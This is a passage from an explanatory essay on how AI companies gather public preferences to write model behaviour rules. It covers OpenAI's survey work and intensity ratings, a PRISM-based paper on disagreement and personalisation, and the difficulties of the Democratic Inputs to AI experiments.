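OpenAI's revision also concentrated on preferences that participants shared, which was the easier part of the task, and left their disagreements with each other for future research. The survey therefore supports publishing a rule early and correcting it when most people turn out to want something else. It provides no evidence about what to do when people disagree, as they will on some questions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of the PRISM dataset, describes the pursuit of a single aligned model as resting on "an illusion of consensus". People were openly divided over how human a model should seem and what guardrails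 it should have. The paper recommends more personalised models and asking people about trade-offs directly.

Simple counts don't show how much people care, and OpenAI's data could help with this. In a follow-up post, OpenAI explains that participants also rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, where the sign shows whether they wanted the behaviour and the size shows how much they cared. With ratings like these, a company could at least notice when a majority with mild preferences was about to overrule a minority that cared much more.

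Even a detailed measurement of preferences goes out of date. OpenAI had earlier funded experiments in collective decision-making under the name Democratic Inputs to AI. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that these were difficult because public opinion shifted often, the selection of participants was biased, and views on polarising issues were hard to combine. Frequent shifts in opinion are a reason not to fix a specification permanently, however long a company waits before fixing it. They also mean that a company that publishes a rule and promises to revise it has to keep paying for new surveys.
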